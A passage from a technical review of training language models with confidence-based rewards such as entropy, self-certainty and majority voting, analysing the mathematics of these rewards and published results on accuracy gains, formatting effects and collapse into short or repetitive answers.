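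The KL penalty cannot prevent this because it compares probabilities, and adding 50 to every logit leaves the divergence from the starting model at zero. Once the top token has nearly all the probability, even sharpening barely affects the output. Changing the logits from (8, 0, 0, 0) to (80, 0, 0, 0) multiplies the reward by ten but raises the top probability by only 0.001. The optimiser would keep changing weights that every other prediction also uses, without improving the prediction at this step.

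Many models normalise the internal state just before the last layer, which can limit the size of the logits. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a common form of normalisation gives the state a length of 64, before any learned rescaling. Without that rescaling, if every row of the last layer's weights has a length of 1, no logit can exceed 64. But training can lengthen the rows and increase the learned scale, so normalisation limits the maximum logit only if both are frozen.

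Logit capping sets a true bound by replacing each score z with c·tanh(z/c), which never exceeds c. The gradient fades as a score nears the cap. With c at 30, a capped score of 29 has only 7% of the original gradient. But the cap also squeezes high scores together. Adding 60 to every raw score at the peak raises the largest capped score from 4.0 to 29.2, but it shrinks the gap to the other tokens to 0.25 and lowers the top probability from 0.95 to 0.30. A reward on the capped maximum would be higher for this far less confident distribution.

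### Detached rewards

Confidence rewards in GRPO are normally detached. So is the reward in *RLP* (2025), which trains a model to produce reasoning that makes the next token of a text more predictable. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the effect of one policy-gradient update on the logits. If the model sampled token y with advantage A, and η is the step size, each logit becomes

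$$z'_v=z_v+\eta A\left(\mathbf{1}[v=y]-p_v\right)$$

When the answer is a single token, maximum logit, top probability, entropy and self-certainty depend only on the distribution the model computes before it draws that token. A rollout that draws "7" therefore earns the same reward as one that draws "12". Every reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Differentiating any of the four measures directly would instead start sharpening the distribution at once.

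With longer answers, rewards differ between rollouts because each token changes the distributions at later steps. Suppose a two-token response begins with "Thus" (probability 0.3) or "Perhaps" (0.7). The entropy at the next step is 0.1 nats after "Thus" and 1.0 after "Perhaps". All rollouts share the first step's entropy of 0.61, so the average-entropy reward is −0.36 for "Thus" responses and −0.81 for "Perhaps" responses, and GRPO makes "Thus" more likely.

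This initially makes the first step less certain. Its entropy rises from 0.61 to 0.69 nats as the probability of "Thus" goes from 0.3 to 0.5, and then begins to fall. A differentiated entropy reward applied at that step would raise the probability of "Perhaps", which the model already preferred. At the second step, the detached reward has no average effect on the choice of token, because no later step depends on that choice.

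A detached reward on any of these measures therefore favours openings that lead to predictable continuations. That may be useful if a clear line of reasoning makes the answer easy to predict, but using a stock phrase or repeating an earlier sentence also makes the following words easy to predict.

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used negative token entropy, averaged over each response, as the reward for GRPO. They describe this reward as encouraging more peaked distributions and as reinforcing chains of thought that lead to confident answers. The second description is more accurate for a detached reward, which can make distributions more peaked only indirectly. They also found that confidence correlated most strongly with accuracy in the last few tokens of a response, and hardly at all in the early ones. A reward computed only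 from those last tokens would still reinforce the reasoning before them, because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage.

### Maximum logit as a detached reward

Detaching the reward removes the most direct way to inflate the maximum logit. The logit changes in the update above sum to zero over the vocabulary, so a policy gradient never directly raises all the logits together. Rollouts are still hard to compare, because the maximum logit at a step equals log p_max + logsumexp(z), and the arbitrary offset is entirely in the second term.

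Suppose rollout A has an average log p_max of −0.1 and an average logsumexp of 18, and rollout B has −0.4 and 19. B gets the higher maximum-logit reward, 18.6 against 17.9, although its predictions are less confident. Adding the same vector to every token's row of weights, as in the earlier counterexample, could raise the logits by an average of 1 along rollout A and leave the average along B unchanged. A would then get the higher reward, 18.9 against 18.6, so two models that behave identically would be trained to favour different rollouts.

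GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes an offset that is constant across all steps but not one that varies with the text. In fluent text, log p_max is often close to zero, so even modest variation in logsumexp could determine the ranking. Training would then favour passages in which the network produces large logits, whether or not it is confident.

These effects follow from the mathematics, and nobody appears to have observed them in training. A limited literature search found no controlled language-model study that uses the raw maximum logit as its reward. He et al. list the confidence rewards used in published methods: self-certainty, token entropy, average sequence log-probability, sequence probability and the top-two gap. The list includes neither the raw maximum logit nor the plain top probability.

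The term "logit-based" can make this gap in the evidence easy to miss. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) uses it for two rewards, the log-probability of an expert's answer given the model's reasoning and that answer's negative perplexity. Both depend only on probabilities, so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change them, and both need a reference answer.

*LC-ERD* (2026) comes closer, because it derives a reward from unnormalised logits. It argues that these logits are equivalent to the Q-values of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where a Q-value is the total future reward expected from taking an action. The best policy there gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where α sets how much the policy values randomness. But adding a constant to every Q-value in a state leaves this policy unchanged, so the policy determines the Q-values only up to an added constant, just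 as softmax probabilities determine logits only up to an added constant.

The offset largely cancels if the reward follows the standard recovery formula. With α at 1 and no discounting of later rewards, the reward for a token is its logit minus the logsumexp at the next step. If the value after the last token is zero, these rewards add up to the sequence log-probability (the sum of each token's logit minus the logsumexp at its own step) plus the logsumexp at the first step. All rollouts for a prompt share that first logsumexp, so GRPO would remove it, leaving a familiar confidence reward that has no offset problem. A method that uses the rewards token by token, instead of summing them over the whole response, would keep some of the offset.

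### Rewarding the token the model drew

The one-token problem disappears if the reward depends on the sampled token. Let the reward be its log-probability, held fixed. Averaging the policy gradient over the tokens the model might draw gives, for logit i,

$$\sum_y p_y\log p_y\left(\mathbf{1}[i=y]-p_i\right)=p_i\left(\log p_i+H\right)$$

A detached reward on the sampled token's log-probability gives, on average, the gradient of negative entropy, whereas a detached reward on the entropy itself has no average effect in a one-token task. The first result also holds for whole responses if the reward is the summed log-probability and the entropy is that of the distribution over responses. It no longer holds if the summed log-probability is divided by response length, because the full gradient then includes an extra term that favours short responses, which a detached reward omits.

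Using the probability p as the reward gives p_i(p_i − Σ_j p_j²), which is half the gradient of Σ_j p_j². That sum is the chance that two independent draws from the model match. Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025) chose it as the objective for whole responses in *Confidence Is All You Need* because they saw majority voting as a way to find the most common output. Their derivation omits the factor of 2, which changes only the step size.

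GRPO's rescaling changes how these gradients fade. As the model grows more confident, it learns from fewer groups, but the remaining updates stay large. At the peak, all eight rollouts in a group of one-token rollouts draw the top token about 65% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups. If exactly one rollout draws another token, its advantage is −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. These values are the same whether the reward is p or log p, because any two distinct rewards in those proportions rescale to the same numbers.

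Rewarding a whole response's probability p produces very different advantages from rewarding log p, even though both rank the responses identically. Suppose eight responses have log-probabilities of −90, −100 and so on down to −160. Rewarding log p gives evenly spaced advantages from +1.53 to −1.53, and the second most likely response gets +1.09. Rewarding p makes the first response's reward about 22,000 times the second's, so after rescaling the first gets +2.65 and all the others get −0.38.

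Li and colleagues did not use GRPO's rescaling, which creates a different problem. They weight the log-probability of each sampled response by p + α, where p is the response's probability, held fixed, and α is a small constant. They report that even α = 0.1 improves convergence and generalisation. But a 300-token response with an average log-probability of −0.3 has a probability of about 10^(−39). With α = 0.1, its weight is therefore 0.1 to any practical precision, as is that of every other response of similar length.

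Raising the log-probability of all sampled responses equally has no effect on average when the samples come from the distribution being trained, because the pushes towards different responses cancel. The paper's algorithm meets this condition at the start of each update because it uses the same temperature for sampling and for the loss. With α at 0.1 and long responses, any systematic learning would therefore have to come from something other than the confidence objective, such as mismatches between the sampling code and the training code. The paper's accuracy gains are weak evidence about rewarding p unless they come from runs with α at zero or very short responses.

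### What the optimum looks like

When the reward is the summed log-probability and the current policy is also the reference for the KL penalty, the best policy for that fixed reward raises each probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales them to sum to 1. With β at 1, this squares the probabilities before rescaling. In the "3 + 4" example, 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, the same result as halving the sampling temperature. Each repetition sharpens the distribution further.

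Keeping the original model as the reference does not necessarily stop this, because the reward grows along with the policy's confidence. The penalised objective for policy π and reference π_ref is

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi(y)\right]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right]$$

When β is below 1, the optimum puts all the probability on the response that is most likely under the reference model. When β is above 1, the optimum stays spread out, with probabilities proportional to π_ref raised to the power β/(β − 1). The training runs described earlier used β values of 0.04 and 0.005, far below 1, so with this reward the penalty would slow the concentration of probability but not prevent it.

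### What the sharpening theorem proves

He and colleagues argue that all rewards derived from a model's own outputs sharpen its initial distribution. Their framework writes most of these rewards in one form:

$$r=\psi\left(\frac{\sigma}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\mathbb{H}(q^i,\pi^i)\right)\qquad \mathbb{H}(q,\pi)=-\sum_v q(v)\log\pi(v)$$

Here ℍ is the cross-entropy between an anchor distribution q and the model's distribution π. The set I contains either the steps of a response or only the distribution over final answers. The sign σ is +1 or −1, and ψ is an increasing function.

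| Reward | Anchor q | Sign σ | Function ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Uniform over the vocabulary | +1 | Subtracts log V |
| Negative token entropy | The model's own distribution | −1 | Identity |
| Average sequence log-probability | All weight on the sampled token | −1 | Identity |
| Sequence probability | All weight on the sampled token | −1 | Exponential of the sum |
| Majority voting | All weight on the sampled answer | −1 | Exponential, in a limiting case |

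The reward rises as the model's distribution approaches a sharp anchor or moves away from a uniform one. The raw maximum logit doesn't fit this form, because cross-entropy depends only on probabilities, which don't change when the same constant is added to every logit.

The theorem itself covers majority voting, which rewards agreement between sampled answers and does not use the output scores directly. At each iteration, the model samples N responses, and those giving the most common answer get a reward of 1. Let p be the total probability of responses with that answer. If training held the reward fixed and ran to the optimum, with the current policy as the reference, p would become

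$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

One real update moves p part of the way to p*. Under two assumptions, repeated updates bring p to 1 at a geometric rate. Responses with the winning answer keep their original relative probabilities, and the probabilities of all other responses fall to zero. The model could still word its solution in many ways, but it would always give the same answer.

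One assumption is that the winning answer never changes. This is reasonable when N is large, because the vote then reliably finds the most probable answer. It is less reasonable with the eight rollouts that He and colleagues used by default. If one answer has a probability of 0.55 and the only other answer has 0.45, the less probable answer wins the vote outright in about 26% of groups.

The other assumption, as stated in the main text, is only that p rises at every iteration. This isn't enough, because p could keep rising towards 0.7 and never reach 1. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. The stated rate of e^(−1/β) holds only if every update reaches the optimum. With β at 1, the gap between p and 1 would then eventually shrink to 37% of its previous value at each iteration. If each update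 covered only a tenth of the distance to the optimum, the gap would shrink to 94%.

The proof also resets the reference to the current policy at every iteration. With a fixed reference, β at 1 and an initial p of 0.40, p would rise only to an optimum of 0.64. The reset matters little at the small values of β common in practice, where the fixed-reference optimum is almost exactly 1. He and colleagues' default runs have no KL penalty, so β does not correspond to any setting in them.

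Their direct test fits the theorem. They trained on four mathematics problems one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step, and the winning answer never changed. Its share began between 6.6% and 15.1%, rose at each of the first ten steps, and reached at least 98.5% on every problem by step 50.

In another test, they made 1,024 updates using fixed rewards from a single round of sampling on 1,024 prompts. The model learned to give the rewarded answers every time, as predicted, but its accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero. The theorem treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't cover how updating shared weights changes the model's answers to questions outside the training set.

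For the other rewards, He and colleagues give what they call a proof sketch. It covers rewards with σ = −1 and relies on the claim that a more probable response always earns a higher reward. The claim is true by definition for sequence probability. It can fail for average log-probability, because a 20-token response with a log-probability of −10 is more probable than a 200-token response with −20, but has a lower average (−0.5 compared with −0.1). It also fails for token entropy in the one-token task, where all responses earn the same reward. The sketch works through only sequence probability and majority voting, so it does not address either case.

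The sketch does not cover self-certainty, because self-certainty has a σ of +1. He et al. acknowledge that it needs a separate analysis and argue only informally that moving away from a uniform distribution favours peaked ones. Their claim that every such method converges towards sharpening is therefore proved for majority voting but remains a well-motivated conjecture for most of the confidence rewards in use.

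### Do Zhang and colleagues' propositions fill the gap?

Zhang and colleagues state three propositions that link confidence rewards to lower entropy. Two assume a tabular softmax policy, which has a separate adjustable logit for every action in every context, so updating one logit leaves the others unchanged. The paper uses an earlier result that, for such a policy, the change in entropy is approximately minus the covariance between each action's log-probability and the change in its logit. Entropy therefore falls when an update raises the logits of likely actions most.

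The proposition on token entropy shows that the expected reward equals minus the policy's average entropy, so maximising the expected reward minimises the average entropy. This describes the objective correctly, but the proposition doesn't include an update rule. When the reward is detached, the update follows only part of the objective's gradient, and in the one-token task it omits the whole gradient.

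In the proof for self-certainty, the p_i − 1/V in the table above comes from differentiating the reward itself. More probable tokens get larger increases, so entropy falls. GRPO doesn't make this update, since it uses the score only to compute advantages. The proposition therefore describes a different training method from the one Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments.

The proposition on average sequence log-probability does treat the reward as a fixed advantage. It assumes the natural policy gradient, which for a tabular policy changes each logit in proportion to its advantage. The argument is that the reward correlates positively with the log-probability, so entropy falls. This is sound when all responses have the same length, but the reward is divided by length and the log-probability in the covariance is not. When lengths differ, a long response can have a high average log-probability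 and a low total, as in the 200-token example, so the covariance can be negative.

Zhang and colleagues observed policy entropy falling steadily under all three rewards, so their conclusion may be right even where the proofs don't match the training method. However, this doesn't show that the rewards caused the fall. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained three small models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on random rewards. Entropy fell in all three, and it also fell in further runs on the Qwen model that drew the random rewards from different distributions. The runs used symmetric clipping, which sets equal limits on how far one update can raise or lower a token's probability relative to the policy that sampled it. To show how much of the fall in entropy comes from a confidence reward,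 an experiment therefore needs a comparison run with random rewards and the same clipping.

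## Does rewarding confidence alone make a model more accurate?

Rewarding confidence alone usually raises accuracy for the first ten or twenty updates, at least on mathematics benchmarks and on the small Qwen models (open models from Alibaba) that most experiments use. After that, accuracy often falls. Much of the early gain comes from models putting answers they could already find into a form that the scoring program accepts. Some results suggest that reasoning also improves, but those experiments have weaker controls.

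### The original results

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* introduced Intuitor, which replaces GRPO's answer key with self-certainty. The paper used it to train Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Qwen2.5-3B is a base model, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Accuracy rose from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH500, a test set of 500 similar problems, and from 67.3% to 79.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Training with the answer key reached 63.6% and 82.6%, so rewarding confidence produced about three-quarters of the answer key's gain without any labels.

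Rewarding confidence gave better results on code than rewarding answers that matched the answer key, although neither run trained on code. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, which requires working programs, rose from 9.3% to 15.3% with the confidence reward, compared with 8.5% using the answer key. Training collapsed on larger models with the original settings, but a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more rollouts fixed this. Qwen2.5-14B then rose from 67.4% to 77.0% on MATH500, slightly above the 75.8% it reached with the answer key.

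Agarwal and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025), rewarded low entropy instead. Gao and colleagues credit them with the first study of entropy minimisation in language model post-training, but consider its analysis limited. Zhang and colleagues attribute two rewards to Agarwal and colleagues' paper, token entropy and sequence log-probability. They tested both in the longer runs described below, after dividing the log-probability by response length.

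Prabhudesai and colleagues call their version of the entropy reward RENT. They trained six instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, four from the Qwen family and one each from Llama and Mistral. All six improved on all five benchmarks, though three of the gains on GSM8K were half a point or less. Except on GSM8K, they trained each model on the test questions, without the answers. That suits their aim of adapting a model to the questions at hand, but it doesn't show that the improvement carries over to new questions.

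The finding that confidence predicts correctness best late in a response came from comparing nine ways of choosing which tokens to score. The tokens of the final answer predicted correctness poorly. One likely reason is that a model often copies its final answer from the line above, which is easy whether or not the answer is right. The comparison was done before any training, so it doesn't show that rewarding only the late tokens would work better.

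van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, nevertheless score only the answer, using the top-two gap. Their method, RLSF, starts ten responses to each question from the model's ten most likely first tokens, and continues each by always taking the most likely next token. It finds the final answer in each response, averages the top-two gap over the answer's tokens, and ranks the responses by the result. In one version, the rankings train a reward model, which then supplies the reward for PPO. In the other, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model on the rankings without a separate reward model.

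The table gives their accuracy results in per cent. The "best of 10" column is the untrained model's accuracy when it generates ten responses and keeps the most confident answer.

| Model and test | Untrained | Untrained, best of 10 | RLSF with PPO | RLSF with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.7 | 58.5 | 58.6 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiArith | 79.4 | 77.8 | 78.1 | 71.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6 | 89.2 | 88.1 | 84.7 |
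| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 96.1 |
| Gemma 2, ARC Easy | 97.0 | 96.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5 | 58.9 | 61.1 | 59.8 |

DPO lowered accuracy on all four arithmetic tests and PPO lowered it on one, although Van Niekerk and colleagues state that RLSF does not harm accuracy. In five of the six rows, the PPO model scores within about a point of the untrained model's best of 10, as we would expect if training taught the model to immediately give the answer it would otherwise have picked from ten attempts.

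Li and colleagues also report large gains for their method, RLSC, which rewards sequence probability. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 10 or 20 steps on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500 and from 10.7% to 32.4% on Minerva Math, another mathematics test. They concede that the untrained model "often fails to function properly" in their evaluation. Using a different set-up, Prabhudesai and colleagues measured 83.4% on MATH500 for the instruction-tuned version of the same model before any confidence training. RLSC may therefore have recovered only part of what ordinary instruction tuning provides. The smoothing constant described earlier is another reason to doubt that the confidence reward produced the gains.

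### What happens in longer runs

Zhang and colleagues trained five Qwen models on the same 7,500 MATH problems and tested them every 20 steps. Each step used 128 problems, so 20 steps covered about a third of the training set. These are some of their results on MATH500, in per cent.

| Model and reward | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
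| Qwen3-1.7B, self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, token entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, token entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, self-certainty | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |

They summarise the pattern as improvement until about step 20, then decline. This fits the first two rows well, but Qwen3-4B trained with token entropy stayed far above its starting accuracy on this test, and the mathematics model was still improving at step 80. Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowing the subject well protects a model as its entropy falls.

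Intuitor's gains also came early. After ten updates, its Qwen2.5-3B model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, according to *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. Both were slightly higher than its final scores. The model trained with the answer key scored lower at that point, with 75.8% and 59.6%, but continued to improve and finished ahead.

The instruction-tuned model in the last row got worse from the start, which seems to conflict with RENT's gains on six such models. The conflict is smaller on GSM8K, the only benchmark where Prabhudesai and colleagues kept the training and test questions separate. Their four Qwen models gained 0.3 to 1.1 points there, and Llama gained 0.2. Only Mistral improved substantially, from 38.1% to 49.2%.

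To find out why base models benefit more, Zhang and colleagues blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = r\,\theta_{\text{instruct}} + (1-r)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

Zhang and colleagues then trained each blend with self-certainty. The base model and the blends with *r* up to 0.15, which had starting entropies from 0.49 to 0.83, improved clearly. The blend with *r* at 0.2 started at 0.44 and the full instruction-tuned model at 0.38, and neither improved much. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method works when a model starts with high enough entropy. But raising *r* also makes the model better at following instructions, so the test doesn't show whether the gains came from high starting entropy or from poor formatting that training could fix. Comparing models that format their answers equally well but differ in entropy would separate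 these explanations.

### What the early gains consist of

A scoring program typically looks for the final answer in a set place, such as a box the prompt asks for, and it marks a correct answer elsewhere as wrong. Zhang and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-3B's answers on MATH500 by correctness and format.

| Answers on MATH500 | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
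| Right answer, wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, right format | 169 | 204 | 233 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | 36 | 2 | 2 |
| All right answers | 291 | 289 | 261 |

The score rose by 28 answers in the first 20 steps, but the total number of right answers fell by two, so better formatting accounts for the whole gain in this run. By step 40, the total number of right answers was 30 below its starting level. Zhang and colleagues report a steeper fall, to 235, but they appear to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers at that step.

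Other results show signs of the same effect. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reports that Qwen3-14B scored 79.4% on MATH500 before training but only 48.0% on GSM8K. Since MATH500 has competition problems and GSM8K has grade-school ones, the low GSM8K score is unlikely to mean that the model couldn't do the arithmetic. Intuitor raised its GSM8K score to 86.4% but its MATH500 score only to 83.4%. The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, largely because it stopped producing repetitive nonsense when prompted in a chat format.

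The same paper used chat-style prompts for every benchmark except MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which it ran in the benchmark's own format. Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-3B's MMLU-Pro score only from 37.7% to 37.9%, while training with the answer key raised it to 40.3%. Intuitor's small gain fits the idea that it mainly taught the model to handle chat prompts, although mathematics training might not help much on a general-knowledge test anyway.

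Training on code followed a similar course. The paper examined responses to ten LiveCodeBench questions from a model trained with Intuitor on programming problems. The model first learned to write valid Python, and later began to reason in words before writing the program. The first change is mostly in format, but the second could be a real improvement in how the model works through a problem.

### Finishing within the limit

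For models that write long chains of reasoning, a limit on response length can also make early gains look like better reasoning. Zhang and colleagues allowed 3,072 tokens per response on MATH500. In one of their examples, Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer to a trigonometry problem after about 2,900 tokens, began checking it by another method, and hit the limit before giving a final answer. After 40 steps of training on token entropy, it solved the problem directly and boxed the answer.

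With the token-entropy reward, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 59.1% to 78.8% over 80 steps. On the 2025 AIME, where responses could run to 20,480 tokens, it rose from 50.0% to 61.5% by step 20 and then fell to 30.8%. Shorter responses would help most where the token limit is tight, and could hurt where a model has room for long reasoning and needs it. The AIME figures are all multiples of 1/26, so the overall fall is only about five questions. But Qwen3-1.7B also gained 11.5 points on MATH500 and lost 7.7 on AIME.

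In another example, the trained model gave a shorter response but missed an arithmetic error. Asked for the remainder of a polynomial division, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it ran out of tokens. After 80 steps of training on token entropy, the model set up the problem correctly but added 5, 7, −12, −8 and −5 to get −5 instead of −13. It gave −5x + 3 as its final answer without checking.

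Zhang and colleagues attribute both the rise and the fall to a loss of "transitional words". They tracked 14 of these, including "but", "wait", "however", "maybe" and "check", which tend to appear where the model's entropy is high. In their account, training removes needless doubt at first, then useful doubt. With self-certainty as the reward, the frequency of these words fell from 0.007 to 0.003 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.054 to 0.034 in Qwen3-1.7B.

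The timing only partly supports this account. In Qwen2.5-3B, most of the fall in word frequency happened in the first 20 steps, while accuracy was rising. In Qwen3-4B, the frequency barely changed after step 20, yet accuracy fell on all three benchmarks between steps 20 and 80. The list also includes "let" and "if", which are common in mathematical writing whether or not the writer has doubts. A more direct test would be to restore the missing words during generation and see whether accuracy recovered.

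### The evidence for better reasoning

Prabhudesai and colleagues provide the best evidence that confidence rewards do more than fix the format. They trained the same six models with a reward for correct formatting alone. The table shows the six models' average accuracy in per cent, calculated from the paper's results. AMC is a school competition easier than AIME, and GPQA is a set of doctoral-level science questions.

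| Benchmark | Untrained | Format reward | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.3 | 79.0 | 80.7 |
| MATH500 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| AMC | 31.5 | 34.7 | 38.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 12.8 |
| GPQA | 23.5 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

Negative entropy beat the format reward in 25 of the 30 comparisons, which formatting alone can't easily explain. But on GSM8K, where the test questions were new to the models, the average advantage comes entirely from Mistral. Across the other five models, average accuracy under the two rewards differed by no more than a tenth of a point. The advantage on the other four benchmarks may therefore be specific to the questions the models trained on.

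Sampling temperature may also contribute to the gain. Prabhudesai and colleagues generated their test answers at a temperature of 0.8, so the models sometimes drew unlikely tokens. Reducing entropy makes this rarer, much as lowering the temperature would. Testing the untrained models at a lower temperature would show how much of the gain is available without training. This explanation doesn't apply to the results from Intuitor or from Zhang and colleagues, because their models always chose the most likely token in accuracy tests.

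### How much depends on Qwen?

Random rewards can also improve a Qwen model. Prabhudesai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewards of 0 or 1 at random, and its average over the five benchmarks rose from 50.2% to 52.8%, the same as with the format reward. Negative entropy reached 57.7%, so about a third of its gain required no information about confidence. Random rewards don't help every Qwen model, however. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reports that they severely damaged the base version of Qwen2.5-3B.

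A model may also have seen benchmark questions during its original training, in which case higher confidence could help it recall answers. The same paper therefore includes results for OLMo-2-7B, whose training data is public. Training with Intuitor raised OLMo's accuracy on MATH500 from 30.2% to 37.2%, compared with 37.4% from training with the answer key. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, compared with 49.4% with the answer key. The mathematics gains are not unique to Qwen. However, OLMo did not show the large improvement on code. It gained half a point on LiveCodeBench and lost 2.3 points on CRUXEval-O, a test of reasoning about code.

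Models that start with low accuracy don't always improve. Training with Intuitor left the base version of Llama-3.2-3B near zero accuracy on MATH, which the Intuitor paper attributes to the model's unfamiliarity with the chat format. Qwen2.5-1.5B started almost as low but improved greatly. This suggests that Qwen base models sometimes produce well-formed answers before this training, which can then reinforce them.

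### Surfacing old knowledge or adding new ability

The case for confidence rewards doesn't depend on training creating new knowledge. Li and colleagues describe their goal as sharpening the distribution around its most likely answer. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* takes its results as evidence that pretrained models have richer hidden abilities than researchers had recognised. If a model can solve a problem but does so in only 40% of its attempts, making that solution reliable is valuable and removes the need to sample many answers each time.

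Training with answer keys may also mainly make existing solutions more reliable. Zhang and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues, who found that correctness rewards raised pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right, but not pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts is right. If so, rewarding confidence could provide much of the same benefit where no answer key exists.

But the breakdown of Qwen2.5-3B's answers counts against this defence for that model. If training had helped it use its existing knowledge better, the total number of right answers should have increased, whatever their format. RLSF's results with PPO support the defence better, because they resemble what the untrained model achieved by choosing among ten attempts, and formatting is a less obvious explanation for that resemblance.

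Testing whether training gave a model new ability or only brought out what it already knew would require many attempts at each question before and after training, with a generous token limit and a scorer that accepts any clear format. If the original model solved a problem in 5% of attempts, at least one of 64 attempts would be right about 96% of the time. Raising its success rate to 60% would be a large practical improvement, but the model could already find the solution. Reliable success on unseen problems that the original model almost never solved would be evidence of new ability. Even 1,000 failed attempts at a problem would leave open a success rate of up to about 0.3%, so the test would need many such problems.

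A confidence reward adds no outside information about which answers are right, so it can't directly teach a solution that the model never produces. But a habit reinforced on easier problems, such as reasoning before writing code, might let the model solve harder ones that it couldn't solve before.

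## How does behaviour go wrong, and does it depend on the measure?

Models trained for confidence alone tend to give answers that either shrink until little reasoning is left or fill with repetition. Some models also lose variety, so allowing extra attempts solves fewer problems than it did before training. The measure matters most when it is a total over the response instead of an average, because rewarding total probability makes answers very short. The effects of averaged measures are harder to predict. Two studies of averaged entropy reported opposite failures, though both failures may be stages of the same process.

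### Five rewards on one model

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with each of five rewards: majority voting and four confidence rewards (self-certainty, token entropy, average sequence log-probability and sequence probability). They tuned each reward's settings separately, starting from their usual eight rollouts and no KL penalty, with one pass through the problems, 64 problems per step and a limit of 7,168 tokens per response.

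Self-certainty and majority voting declined slowly and did not collapse within the single pass. Sequence probability led to very short answers. Token entropy and average log-probability led to repetition.

Rewarding sequence probability leads to short answers because that probability falls with length. Leaving out ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each multiplies the reward by 2.9, whether or not the solution needed them.

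GRPO may make this worse. Dividing by the standard deviation normally scales up tiny differences in reward, but GRPO code usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is 10^(−6) and the most probable response in a group has a probability of 10^(−20), every advantage is practically zero. With an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, only responses shorter than about 46 tokens have a probability above 10^(−6), so nearly all the learning would come from groups that contain a very short or very predictable response. This is conjecture, but counting the groups that produce a usable update would test it.

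Repetition has a different cause, which according to He and colleagues is the averaging of entropy over tokens. Suppose one rollout solves a problem in 500 tokens with an average entropy of 0.3 nats. Another writes the same solution, then repeats its last sentence up to the 7,168-token limit, with an average entropy of 0.01 nats over the repeated tokens. The second rollout's overall average is 0.03 nats, a tenth of the first's. A rollout that happens to loop can therefore score far better than the rest of its group, and GRPO then makes all its tokens more likely, including those that started the loop.

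The slow decline under self-certainty is harder to explain. He and colleagues suggest that moving away from a uniform distribution at each position is less aggressive than maximising probability directly. But the model may also have learned little from this reward, since the self-certainty runs neither collapsed nor improved much when they varied the number of rollouts.

### Self-certainty can collapse too

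Self-certainty also fails badly with harder training. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding it alone reduced responses to templates of about 100 tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 0.0% by step 340. Their learning rate was three times the default of He and colleagues, and 340 steps took the model through the MATH training problems between five and six times. A KL penalty with β = 0.005 did not prevent the collapse.

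Their answer-voting reward also ended at 0.0%, but entropy rose and responses got longer. A vote depends only on final answers, so a model that gives the same answer to every question earns the full reward. Joarder and colleagues cite an earlier study by Shafayat and colleagues that observed this kind of collapse. Once all the rollouts agree, their advantages are zero and the reward no longer constrains the wording, which might explain the drift towards longer text. However, He and colleagues saw entropy fall under majority voting, so it does not always rise.

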